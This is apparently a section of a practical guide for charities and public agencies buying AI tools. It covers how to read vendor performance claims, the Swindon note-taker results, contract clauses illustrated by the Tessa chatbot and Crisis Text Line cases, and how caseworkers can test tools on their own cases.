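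Vendors gave much less detail about their training data. One said it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" but did not describe them, and another said it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Of the 21 vendors that gave no performance results, 18 mentioned some measure of performance without giving a number. Several vendors answered the performance question with a business benefit, such as cutting report-writing time by 70% to 90%.

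Even a number can mislead if the vendor and the buyer define the metric differently. The vendor of an office chatbot reported "precision" of 79.5% against a target of 90%. It used "precision" to mean the share of answers that were correct and addressed the question, so a buyer expecting the share of flags that were correct would misread the figure.

The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, so a vendor with a low score may still have a good product. These vendors had chosen to take part in a coalition that promotes disclosure, so other vendors may well disclose less.

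### Why vendors disclose little

Vendors told the researchers they worried about public records laws, because competitors can request what a vendor writes to a government agency. One vendor would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". The coalition keeps a searchable public registry of completed forms, which encourages vendors to write for future customers, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Other vendors could not answer some questions because they rent their model.

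A vague answer also costs a vendor little, because the coalition checks mainly that a form is complete.

Kuehnert and colleagues therefore advise governments to use the form to start a conversation with the vendor rather than as a technical evaluation, because a vague answer gives the buyer something to ask about. If a vendor manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", the buyer can ask who does the reviewing and what they have found. A city privacy specialist recalled that one vendor did its best with the form because it trusted that the city was not trying to trap it. TechBetter's *New research*, a summary by one of the study's authors, suggests judging a completed form by whether it gives the buyer and vendor enough to talk about.

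This advice suits a city with privacy staff and a contract large enough to hold a vendor's attention. A charity buying ten licences may get only one sales call. The evidence that good relationships produce better answers comes from a few interviews, not from a comparison of vendors' answers before and after follow-up questions. A manager who has spent months getting to know a vendor may also find it harder to turn the product down. A buyer can limit that risk by setting a date after which it will treat a missing answer as a no.

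### Taking a performance claim apart

To judge a performance claim, a buyer needs to know who ran the test, which cases they used, what they measured, and what they compared the tool with. One completed FactSheet listed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A housing charity might hear the same claim about a chatbot that will answer 200 tenants a month.

The choice of test questions can change the accuracy figure a great deal. Suppose the vendor tested 80 simple questions, about things like opening hours, and 20 harder ones about deadlines and eligibility. The chatbot got 78 of the simple questions and 12 of the hard ones right, for an overall accuracy of 90%. If half the charity's tenants ask hard questions, accuracy drops to about 79%. More than 40 tenants a month would get a wrong answer, nearly all of them about a deadline or eligibility.

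The number of test cases matters too. A chatbot that gets 18 of 20 questions right scores 90%, but its true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. With 900 right out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 88% and 92%.

"Response accuracy" can also mean different things. The vendor might have counted a reply as accurate as long as it contained nothing false, even if it left out the exception that applied to the tenant. The vendor might also have excluded questions the chatbot declined to answer.

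To judge whether the chatbot would be an improvement, the charity needs to know how tenants fare now. If its advisers get 97% of answers right, a less accurate chatbot would be worse for tenants who would have reached an adviser. It may still help those who would have given up waiting on the phone.

Finally, "internal testing" means that the vendor evaluated its own product. Its engineers may have adjusted the chatbot until it did well on the test questions, in which case it will do worse on new ones. This is one reason for buyers to test the chatbot on their own cases.

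### The Swindon time savings

Claims about AI note-takers are more often about time. In November 2026 the UK government promoted its new guidance on AI in social care with results from Swindon Borough Council in England. Swindon had tried the Beam product that Worcestershire wants its social workers to use, which was then called Magic Notes. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) credits the tool with a 63% reduction in administrative time. It also reports that the average conversation for a Care Act assessment, which establishes what care an adult needs, fell from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes, and the write-up from 4 hours to 1.5. The original announcement, Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024), gives 35 minutes for the conversation. The discrepancy is small,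 but a buyer should look for the original source of any figure it plans to rely on.

Nineteen social workers and one support officer used the tool in 184 meetings between April and July 2024. That is about nine meetings each, few enough that staff could have chosen only meetings that suited it. Solihull, another English council, piloted the same product with 20 volunteers, according to CIPFA's *Solihull Metropolitan Borough Council*. Volunteers probably also take to new software more readily than the colleagues who get it later.

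The 63% figure seems to cover only the time spent writing up one kind of assessment, which fell from 4 hours to 1.5, a cut of 62.5%. If a social worker spends 10 hours of a 37-hour week on these write-ups, a 63% cut saves 6.3 hours, or 17% of the week. Other councils have reported different figures for different measures. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* reports that staff submitted assessments and reports 65% faster, but that their weekly administrative time fell by 46%.

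The shorter conversation may not be a benefit. A social worker who doesn't have to take notes can finish a visit faster, but 55 minutes is a lot to attribute to note-taking alone. Social workers may also be asking fewer questions. Swindon presents the tool as a way to give staff more time with people, so another council should ask why the conversations are 55 minutes shorter.

The average time for a write-up before the pilot is also uncertain. Swindon puts it at four hours, but Beam's *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers* gives "up to four hours". If four hours was the longest write-up, the typical saving was smaller. The pilot also introduced two new assessment templates, and a better template can save time without any AI. A comparison group using only the templates would have shown how much the AI added.

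Beam calls the Swindon evaluation independent. According to Socitm's *Magic Notes for adult social care*, the council produced it, using baseline time studies and staff surveys. Council staff don't work for Beam, but they were judging a product their council had chosen, and the council signed a new six-month contract after the pilot.

Swindon's announcement contains no count of errors in the notes. Beam later commissioned two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, an AI research body, to study the tool's use by 91 staff in Swindon and two other councils. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that staff rated the tool 4.26 out of 5 on average, and several of the 11 the researchers interviewed said it saved them a lot of time. Some had also found misspelled names, assumptions about a person's needs, and details that never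 came up in the conversation. Correcting a draft could be slow, so another buyer needs to ask whether the 1.5 hours for a write-up includes checking and corrections.

The time figures also don't measure what happened to clients. The British Association of Social Workers asked whether the hours saved would go to the people receiving care or lead to larger caseloads. Beam does not know yet. In *From paperwork to people*, Beam's chief executive lists how the saved time is used among the things to learn from Kent, which had by then expanded from a pilot with 29 staff to 1,100 users. The gap is common. Eichler (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research organization, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils and found that evaluations of AI tools focused more on efficiency than on outcomes for people.

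Several councils have reported savings with this product, so it probably cuts writing time. The Swindon figures are a poor guide to how much another office would save, and they are no evidence that the records or the care improved.

Buyers can also come to rely on a vendor's figure as a safeguard. Newcastle City Council uses the same product, and its public record of the tool lists faulty transcripts as a risk, particularly for people with strong accents or atypical language. The record includes staff checks and Beam's reported 98% transcription accuracy among its safeguards. If that means 98% of words are correct, a half-hour conversation of 4,500 words would contain 90 wrong ones. Most would be harmless, but writing "can" for "can't" could change an assessment of whether a woman can wash herself. An average across all speakers also doesn't measure accuracy for people with strong accents.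 And the figure covers only the transcript, although the summary usually matters most for the case file.

### Follow-up questions for the vendor

The evasive answers below quote completed FactSheets from the study by Kuehnert and colleagues. The good answers are invented, for an AI note-taker.

| Question | Good answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did you test it on? | 300 recorded visits from two councils, 40 of them with an interpreter | "Proprietary" data |
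| What was the result, and what counted as an error? | Two social workers checked each summary against the recording. 9% left out a care need | "High accuracy" |
| When does it do badly? | In group meetings, where it confuses the speakers | It will "totally depend on the use case" |
| Does it do worse for some clients? | Yes, errors double when there is an interpreter. Here are the figures | We have "a mandatory human review process" |
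| What data did the model learn from? | We rent the model and don't know. We don't train it on your clients' data | "Diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet" |
| How often does the model change? | Twice last year. We repeated the test each time and can send you both results | "Frequently" |

Most good answers from a vendor include something the buyer would rather not hear. A vendor that can describe where its tool fails has probably looked for failures. "We don't know" is a fair answer to questions about how a rented model was trained, but not to questions about how well the tool performs, because the vendor can test its finished product no matter who trained the model.

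For a risk score or other tool that flags cases, the buyer should ask for four counts from the vendor's test: correct flags, false alarms, missed cases, and cases the tool correctly left unflagged. The buyer can calculate the precision and the base rate from these counts, without relying on whichever percentage the vendor chose to flatter the tool. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* notes that non-experts sometimes confuse precision with accuracy, and recommends asking a technical expert what the figures imply.

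Vendors should answer in writing and attach the test report if there is one. The buyer can then make the important answers part of the contract.

### Asking another buyer

An organization that already uses the product can answer questions that the vendor can't or won't. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Choosing and managing software and IT suppliers* (2026) advises care providers to ask companies that would run their IT for references from organizations with similar needs. The same advice applies to AI, but a vendor will name its happiest customers, so a buyer can also ask for one that stopped using the tool. News reports and public records can identify other customers. Newcastle's record, for example, names the companies whose models the product uses and gives an email address for the team responsible.

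The best person to ask about a tool is someone who uses it every week. In an endorsement in Social Care Today, a Swindon director praised the product's accuracy but gave no figure. A practitioner in the Turing researchers' study reported that colleagues had got poor results in meetings about several clients because the tool did not capture everything. A manager who wants a note-taker for team meetings would learn more from the practitioner.

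The caller can ask that person how long it takes to check a draft, which colleagues have given up on the tool, and what it last got badly wrong. If nobody can remember a mistake, most likely nobody is checking. The caller should also ask who noticed the last error and how quickly the vendor fixed it. Asking for the evaluation itself also helps, since the published summary may leave out disappointing results.

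The other organization should resemble the buyer. Kent's experience with 1,100 users is of limited use to a charity with four caseworkers and no IT department.

### What security certificates show

Vendors often answer questions about quality with a list of certificates. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls for security and sometimes other matters, such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Cyber Essentials Plus, which Newcastle cites for Beam, is a UK scheme in which an assessor tests basic defences against common attacks.

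These documents are worth having because a note-taker or chatbot handles very private information, but they do not show whether a summary is accurate or a risk score treats families fairly. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies use such certificates as a rough sign of sound practice, and that no comparable scheme covers bias or a model's behavior. A newer standard, ISO 42001, concerns AI, but it certifies how a company manages its AI work and does not set an acceptable error rate for a product.

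A buyer without technical staff can check whose name is on the certificate, which product it covers and when it expires. A small vendor may present its cloud provider's certificate, which does not cover the vendor's own staff and software. In a SOC 2 report, the buyer should look for the exceptions, where the accountant lists controls that failed. Some items on a vendor's list may not be certificates. The FactSheet's examples of certifications include HIPAA and FERPA, which are US privacy laws, so a vendor that lists them is only stating that it complies.

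### When the vendor will not answer

If a vendor doesn't answer a question, the buyer first needs to find out why. A vendor that fears a competitor will obtain its answers may be willing to show a test report on a video call or under a confidentiality agreement. A public agency should get legal advice before promising secrecy, because public records law may override the promise. If the vendor doesn't know the answer, it can ask its own supplier. If the vendor has never tested the product, that is important for the buyer to know, and the buyer can ask to run its own test.

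How much a refusal matters depends on what the tool does. An office can do without performance figures for software that tidies up internal meeting notes. But the buyer should turn down a tool that makes decisions about clients or answers them directly if the vendor offers no test results and allows no test, because the vendor has given no reason to believe the tool works.

A small charity can rarely make a vendor answer 23 questions, but it can ask what the vendor tested the tool on, how often the tool was wrong, and when it performs badly. A vendor that has tested its product can answer these questions in one email. The charity can also check the coalition's registry, or a public record like Newcastle's, for answers the vendor has already given to someone else. According to the City of San José's *Join the Coalition*, nonprofits may join the coalition. A charity that delivers services for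 a council can ask whether the council has already examined the product.

The vendor may not reply, which is likely when the tool is a free feature from a very large software company. The charity can then keep client information out of the tool and use it only for work that staff can check completely, such as shortening a letter they wrote.

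## Writing a contract that allows oversight

A vendor's answers are hard to enforce unless they are in the contract. The contract also determines whether the buyer can check those answers later, because the vendor usually holds the records and has little reason to grant new rights after the buyer has signed.

State AI contracts contain few provisions for oversight. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) sorts 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77%. Transparency, which includes audit rights and reporting duties, accounted for 5.3%, and fairness and accountability for 2.4%. That 2.4% is about 90 provisions, so more than half of the contracts had no fairness or accountability provisions. In a larger set of state AI contracts, the average length was seven years, so an omission can last a long time.

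### How a vendor changed the Tessa chatbot

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) is a US charity whose helpline served nearly 70,000 people in 2022. In 2018 it funded researchers at Washington University in St. Louis to study how technology could help people who never receive treatment. KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* describes the resulting chatbot, Tessa, which led users through a course on body image. The researchers wrote its replies in advance, and a company now called Cass ran the software.

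At that stage the researchers could read every conversation. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how seven of them reviewed the transcripts each month for six months. They read about 105,000 messages from the chatbot, Tessa, and 52,129 from users, in at most 60 hours in total. One user wrote, "I hate my appearance, my personality sucks", and Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" The researchers could rewrite such replies without waiting for the company, and in the last months they found only minor errors.

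NEDA put the chatbot Tessa on its website in February 2022. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), the charity paid nothing for it and meant it for visitors at risk of an eating disorder, not for people who already had one. Later in 2022, Cass added generative AI to its chatbots, which let Tessa compose new answers. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called this part of a "systems upgrade" that NEDA's contract covered. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told the charity and that NEDA would not have approved the change.

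Users knew even less. Nobody in the eating disorder community knew that Tessa could write its own answers. NEDA promoted it as "a meaningful prevention resource". Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* quotes a conversation in which Tessa called itself "AI-powered" and offered support to people struggling with eating disorders, although it was not meant for them. Rauws said that the generated answers carried disclaimers and that the weight-loss advice included a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider.

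The first known complaint came in October 2022. The head of another eating disorders charity had screenshots of Tessa recommending fruit over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips", and NEDA passed them on. The text soon disappeared. Rauws said it was part of Tessa's script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the research team, denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said NEDA had reported a bad answer from the generative feature in early 2023. Thompson didn't know which incident Rauws meant.

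In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline staff, who had just formed a union, that the helpline would close, with "a transition to Tessa," its chatbot, around June 1. It denied that the union was the reason and later said that Tessa was never meant as a replacement. News of the closure led many people to try Tessa, including Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood. Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. A psychologist got similar advice. Maxwell told Fortune (2023) that NEDA officials first called her claims a lie in a social media post, then deleted it after she sent screenshots. NEDA took the chatbot down on May 30, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

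Thompson first said, in VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), that "bad actors" had been trying to trick Tessa during a 600% surge in traffic. Even then, Thompson said, only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages were off script. That is still about 25 messages, and Maxwell had opened with an ordinary question about how Tessa supports people with eating disorders.

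The two accounts of the contract don't necessarily conflict. If it gave Cass a general right to upgrade its service, Cass could have added the feature without asking, and NEDA might never have guessed that "upgrade" included replacing scripted answers. The clause that would have mattered most is one requiring notice of changes and the buyer's consent. California Courts' *GenAI Contract Provisions* cover the first part. They require a contractor to notify the court immediately, in writing, if it intends to include generative AI in what it delivers. A charity could ask for something like this:

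> The supplier will give us 30 days' written notice, in plain language, of any change that could affect what the tool tells our clients. The change will not reach our clients until we agree in writing.

The notice has to be in plain language, because NEDA would have learned very little from Cass's name for the change, "enhanced question and answer feature". A vendor that rents its model may not be able to promise the buyer a veto, since its supplier can retire the old version. In that case the buyer can ask for time to retest the tool and the right to end the contract without a penalty.

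Access to the conversations would probably have helped too. At the original researchers' pace, one person could read 25,000 messages in about ten hours. But NEDA would have had to assign someone to read them, and it was closing its helpline partly because staff could not keep up with demand.

### Crisis Text Line and the reuse of clients' words

A contract also has to limit what the vendor may do with the information it receives. Crisis Text Line, a US charity whose volunteers answer text messages from people in crisis, got into trouble over the use of its information by a company it had helped create.

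The charity's website once promised "no commercial use. Never ever ever." Reierson (2024), a former volunteer and critic of the charity, found in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* that the promise had disappeared by late July 2017. A for-profit company called Loris.ai was formed that November. It had the same chief executive as the charity, and in January 2018 it obtained a licence to use the charity's conversations with identifying details removed.

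One of the board members who approved the arrangement, danah boyd, later explained why in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022). The charity needed income and had refused offers to buy its data outright. Loris planned to train companies' staff in the skills that crisis counselors learn, and the charity kept a share in the company. In boyd's account, the data agreement was narrow. Loris would get restricted access to conversations without identifying details, and could use them only to develop training meant to benefit people's mental health.

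By 2021, however, Loris was selling software that helped customer service agents respond to a customer's tone. The company advertised that lessons from nearly 200 million messages were at the core of its AI, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

After Politico reported on the arrangement in January 2022, the charity replied that the data was anonymous, that its relationship with Loris was public, and that every texter had consented to its terms of service. It also said Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020. A Stanford privacy researcher questioned whether people in crisis could give meaningful consent, and boyd had always assumed that nobody in crisis would read the terms. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), whose earlier letter the charity had cited in its defence, responded that commercial use of such messages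 crossed an ethical line however thoroughly the charity had anonymised them.

The charity ended the data sharing within days of the report. It told users in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had asked Loris to delete the data. In *Response From Crisis Text Line*, its current chief executive, Trujillo (2025), adds that the charity cut all ties with Loris in 2022, never monetized personally identifiable information, and made no financial gain from the relationship. boyd's post says of voting for the data sharing, "Knowing what I know now, I would not have."

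Deleting the transcripts doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them, so the contract has to set limits before the vendor receives any data. The clause should allow the vendor to use client data only to provide the service to this buyer, and should forbid training or product development without separate written consent. It should also cover anonymized data, because that is what Loris received. The California Department of Technology's *GenAI Special Provisions* (2025) treat both what the state types into a tool and what the tool generates from it as state data, which a clause about "uploaded records" might not cover.

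A charity can get such limits even when it doesn't pay for the software. Shout, a UK text line, uses software from the US charity Crisis Text Line under a free licence. Shout told the BBC that its data agreement lets Crisis Text Line use the data only to provide and improve the platform Shout runs on. Both organizations said that none of Shout's data went to Loris.

In the UK and the EU, data protection law already requires a written contract with any company that handles personal data on an organization's behalf. The company must follow the organization's instructions, delete or return the data when the service ends, and allow audits of how it handles the data. These duties also apply to free tools, so a charity there that uses one is entitled to ask for the vendor's data processing agreement.

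### What each clause makes possible

Later checks depend on eight kinds of clause.

| Clause | What the buyer can do with it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to logs and outputs | Count errors and reconstruct what happened in a case | The vendor chooses what the buyer sees |
| Testing and outside audit | Try hard cases and bring in an examiner | The vendor can refuse, or the licence may forbid it |
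| Notice of and consent to changes | Retest before clients meet the new version | Old test results describe a tool that has gone |
| Limits on data reuse | Tell clients truthfully where their words go | Client data may shape products for other customers |
| Performance levels with remedies | Demand repairs, or leave, when errors pass an agreed number | "High accuracy" stays a sales phrase |
| Help with appeals | Explain a decision to the client and a judge | The agency defends a result it can't explain |
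| Liability | Recover some of the cost of the vendor's mistakes | The buyer pays for them |
| Exit with the data | Switch tools and keep the case records | The buyer renews because leaving is too hard |

A useful log holds each input and output, the date and the version of the tool. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring that staff can override every AI recommendation, and that the system records both the recommendation and the final decision. The agency can then count how often staff disagree with the tool. For an AI note-taker, the agency also needs the recording for long enough to compare it with the draft. A few weeks is usually enough, and keeping recordings of clients for years creates its own risk.

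The testing and audit clause should name what an examiner may see: outputs only, data and documents, or the model itself. A vendor that rents its model from another company can't offer access to the model itself. A small buyer can settle for permission to run its own test cases and show the results to an outside expert, which requires almost nothing of the vendor. The buyer should also check whether the standard licence bans testing the product or publishing the results.

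**Performance levels.** The contract has to define an error and how the parties will count errors. Suppose a vendor promises that no more than 5% of summaries will leave out a care need, and the buyer checks 100 summaries a quarter. If the contract penalizes the vendor for more than five omissions, a tool with a true error rate of 5% will fail about 38% of the time by chance. If the penalty starts at ten omissions, that tool will fail about 3% of the time, while a tool with a true error rate of 15% will still fail more than 90% of the time. A vendor is more likely to accept the second version, and Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands about accuracy can prolong or end negotiations. The remedies can escalate from a repair within two weeks to a refund and finally the right to leave the contract without charge.

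**Appeals.** When a client challenges a decision, the agency needs the data, the rule or score, and the version of the tool used to make the decision before the appeal deadline. Kim and Kesari cite an Idaho agency that refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits, saying the formula was a vendor's trade secret. A clause can settle this in advance by requiring the vendor to give the person affected the reasons for an individual decision.

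**Liability.** Many software contracts cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A charity that pays £1,200 a year could recover at most £1,200, and one with a donated licence might recover nothing. A higher cap for data breaches is often the most a small buyer can negotiate. Buyers should also check for a clause that requires them to cover the vendor's losses.

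To leave a vendor, the buyer needs its records in a format that other software can open, a few months of overlap between the old system and its replacement, and written confirmation that the vendor and its suppliers have deleted their copies. A public agency also needs a date on which it can reconsider the contract. Kim and Kesari propose making renewal depend on performance, or "no test, no renewal". They point to Michigan, which replaced its failed system for detecting unemployment fraud with one from Deloitte, under a ten-year contract projected to cost $78 million. In their reading, neither the new contract nor the original included meaningful provisions for independent performance audits.

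### Four sets of model terms

A buyer can start from one of several sets of these clauses that governments and their networks have published. The clauses bind a charity's vendor only once the vendor signs a contract that includes them.

| Model terms | Who has to use them | What a small buyer can copy |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI Coalition vendor agreement | Nobody. US agencies may attach it to a contract | The addendum format, and its clauses on auditing |
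| EU model contractual clauses | Nobody. Written for public buyers in the EU | The light version, after removing what doesn't apply |
| US memorandum M-25-22 | Federal agencies | The limits on training with the buyer's data, and on lock-in |
| Australia's AI model clauses | Written for the Australian government's buyers | Terms for a supplier that uses AI in its own work |

The GovAI Coalition, which also publishes the disclosure form, wrote its agreement as an addendum of AI terms that an agency attaches to its ordinary contract. The coalition's working group says the terms should "give agencies more teeth on AI-specific issues". The format suits a small buyer because the vendor's lawyers can review a few extra pages without reopening their own contract.

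The EU clauses have a longer version for high-risk AI systems and a shorter one for all others. High-risk is a legal category in the EU's AI Act that includes many tools for deciding who gets public benefits. According to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, the longer version largely follows the Act's own requirements, such as keeping logs and allowing human oversight, and private companies are likely to borrow the terms too. The clauses are not EU law, and the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) opens with a disclaimer that they don't reflect the Commission's official position.

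The light version still leaves a lot of work to the buyer. In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, a critique of the 2023 edition, procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells expected most AI purchases to fall under the light version and pointed out that buyers would have to decide which clauses to use and which standards to cite. An office without a lawyer would struggle to do that. Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map* can save some time, since it compares the two versions article by article.

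In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-25-22, which instructed federal agencies to bar vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent, and to protect their own ability to change suppliers. The memo doesn't bind states, cities or charities, but a charity can point out to a vendor with federal customers that the vendor has probably accepted similar terms already.

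The Australian government's clauses are useful when a buyer hires people and discovers that they use AI, a situation the other sets tend to neglect. A charity that pays a consultant to evaluate its services, or a firm to transcribe interviews, can require the supplier to disclose its AI tools and get permission before putting client information into them.

### When the vendor will not negotiate

Small buyers often cannot negotiate. A worker clicks "I agree" and accepts the vendor's standard terms, which in many cases let the vendor change them later. The buyer can still choose between products by comparing their terms. It should search each product's terms for "train", "improve", "change" and "terminate", and save a dated copy. Business accounts often have better data terms than free personal ones, so moving staff to business accounts may achieve more than arguing with the vendor.

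The buyer can also email the vendor one or two questions, such as "Do you use our data to train any model?" A clear written answer is useful, but standard terms often exclude promises made outside the contract, so it is safer to put the promise on the order form or in a short letter that both sides sign.

Donated licences weaken a charity's bargaining position in a different way, because the charity may feel awkward making demands in return for a gift. Tessa was free, but its users still bore the risk. A donor is sometimes easier to persuade than a salesperson, since it wants a success to publicize and has no sale to lose. A charity can ask for the data terms, notice of changes and the price after the free period as conditions of accepting the gift.

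A tool's danger to clients depends on what it does, so an organization that reviews only purchases above a set price can miss dangerous tools. If fifteen caseworkers each claim £20 a month for a subscription, their employer pays £3,600 a year, but no single claim reaches a £500 review limit. The organization can require approval for any tool that receives client information or communicates with clients, whatever its price. It can then combine the subscriptions into one business account and ask for better terms as a larger customer. The same rule should cover emergency purchases, contracts awarded without competitive bidding, and AI features added when an older software contract renews.

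An agency that joins another body's contract may never read the terms that body negotiated. More than four out of five state AI contracts in the dataset that Kim and Kesari cite went through one cooperative purchasing program, NASPO ValuePoint. Cooperative buying can increase bargaining power, but everyone who joins inherits any gaps in the original contract. The GovAI Coalition Contract Hub lets agencies search for existing AI contracts to join or copy. Before joining one, an agency should check that it can use the audit and exit rights without going through the lead buyer, and ask for a short addendum to cover anything missing. Agencies that buy jointly from the start avoid some of these gaps.

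### If the buyer can win only three clauses

An organization should insist first on a clause limiting data reuse, because a breach of it would be the hardest to fix. Once a model has been trained on clients' words, the organization can't take them back out, even if it stops using the tool. The clause is also among the easiest to get, since many vendors already offer it to business customers. If a vendor refuses, the organization should not give the tool any client information.

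The second clause should give the organization access to the tool's logs and outputs. Staff can't count errors, investigate a complaint or help a client appeal without a record of what the tool did. An outside examiner can also use these records, even if the vendor won't allow a full audit. For an eligibility system or a risk score, the clause must cover the data and the rule or score behind each decision.

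The third is notice of changes, with the right to leave without a penalty if the buyer objects. A test covers only the version tested, and a vendor can replace that version overnight. Requiring the buyer's consent to changes would be better, but a small customer of a large software company is unlikely to get that. The right to leave lets the buyer act on the notice, and a buyer can often get the same effect by paying monthly instead of signing for three years.

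Performance levels and liability rank lower for a small buyer because it may have to sue to enforce them, and lawsuits between agencies and vendors are slow and expensive even for a state. A public agency buying a system that decides benefits should insist on more than three clauses. It has more money to offer and a legal duty to explain its decisions, so it should reject a vendor that refuses to help with appeals or allow an audit.

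## Testing the tool on the organization's own cases

Even honest test results from a vendor come from cases the vendor chose. A buyer whose clients are older, speak other languages or have messier files may get very different results, so it should try the tool on its own cases before any client depends on it. Two caseworkers who know the work can do this without a data scientist. Few organizations seem to test their tools carefully. An Ada Lovelace Institute report described councils' evaluation of AI note-takers in social work as "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

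### A test that two caseworkers can run

The workers first pick about 60 past cases. They draw 40 at random, for instance by taking every tenth closed file, to estimate how the tool will do in an ordinary week. They choose the other 20 deliberately from hard or rare cases, such as a visit with an interpreter or a disclosure of abuse halfway through a conversation about rent. They should report the error rates for the two sets separately, because a combined rate would depend on how many hard cases they included.

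Next, the two workers each write down the right answers alone, before seeing any output, because it is easy to agree with a fluent draft. Then they compare answers. They shouldn't just copy the old decision from the file, which may have been wrong. Some cases will remain arguable, as staff at the Canadian child welfare agency found with their case notes, and the workers can accept either answer or leave those cases out. They also need to remove names or confirm that the vendor's data agreement covers the test.

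The testers then run the tool as staff would use it, including with poor scans and a phone on the kitchen table. They record the date and the tool's version, and score each error by how much it could harm the client.

| Level | Meaning | Example | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave | Could cause a wrong decision or leave someone in danger | The draft omits that a client has stopped eating | None in all 60 cases |
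| Serious | Staff must correct it before anyone relies on it | The draft names the wrong benefit | At most 4 of the 40 random cases |
| Minor | No effect on the client | A misspelled street | No limit |

The pass marks here are examples. The team should write down its own before the test, because after two days' work on a promising tool, almost any result can look acceptable. The Center for Public Sector AI gives its green grade only to proposals that define failure as well as success, with input from users. One way to choose a fair pass mark is to score 20 notes or decisions that staff produced without the tool.

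At 15 minutes a case, the 60 cases take each worker 15 hours, or about two working days. UK councils may get some help with the testing. The Local Government Association, their membership body, offered £25,000 for a practical guide to evaluating AI (*AI Evaluation Toolkit for Local Authorities*, tender notice, 2025).

### Adapting the test to each kind of tool

| Tool | Test material | Right answer | Error to look for first |
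|---|---|---|---|
| AI note-taker | Acted conversations, or visits recorded with consent | A list of facts the note must contain | A need or danger left out |
| Chatbot | Real questions from calls and emails, in clients' own words | An answer an adviser has checked against current rules | A confident wrong answer about a deadline or a right |
| Eligibility system | Old applications, plus invented ones on either side of each limit | The result worked out by hand | An eligible person refused |
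| Risk score | Old cases whose outcome is known | What happened later | A missed case |

Eligibility systems are the easiest to test. Fixed rules give the same result every time, so workers need a varied set of test cases more than a large one. They can enter a household one dollar under the income limit, another one dollar over it, one with a baby born mid-month, and one with someone who qualifies for an exemption.

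Testing risk scores takes more care. The tool should get only the information that staff had on the day of the original decision, because a closed file often reveals how the case ended. The cases should also be ones the vendor did not use to build the score. If the outcome is rare, a random sample will include few cases with it. At a base rate of 2%, 60 random cases would contain about one. The workers can instead choose 30 cases with the outcome and 30 without, but the test will then overstate the tool's precision. Suppose the tool catches 24 of the first 30 and wrongly flags 3 of the others. In the test, 24 of its 27 flags are right, or 89%. Using the precision formula with a base rate of 2%, only about 14% of its flags would be right.

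Most offices have no recordings of past visits, so they usually have to test an AI note-taker on acted ones. One worker plays a client from a script containing 20 facts, another conducts the assessment, and both check the tool's draft against the script. They should score the text that will go into the file as well as the transcript, although Global Government Forum's *Transcribing trust* points out that summaries are harder to evaluate.

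| Error | What happened in the visit | What the draft contains |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | He mentions two falls last month | No falls |
| Invention | Nobody mentions a doctor | A referral to his doctor |
| Wrong speaker | His daughter says he forgets his pills | He reports forgetting his pills |
| Unsupported inference | He says he is tired | He has low mood |

Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because nothing in the draft looks wrong. A reviewer has to compare the draft with the script to find the missing falls.

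### Accents and speech impairments

A note-taker's draft also depends on how well the software recognizes the client's speech. The standard measure is the word error rate, which divides the number of wrong, missing and added words by the number of words spoken. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026) reports that the best system's rate is about 2% for people reading aloud and 5% to 12% for spontaneous speech. Slang and emotion can raise the rate. Actors in a test should therefore learn the facts and talk freely instead of reading the script aloud.

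Error rates also differ between groups. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested four companies' systems on recordings of English speakers from the Pacific Northwest. The average word error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican Americans. The companies differed more than the groups did. Amazon's rates ranged from 7% to 13%, so its worst result for any group was better than the best result from Apple, Google or IBM. These systems have probably changed, but a buyer worried about one group of clients may gain more by comparing products than by trying to correct a poor one.

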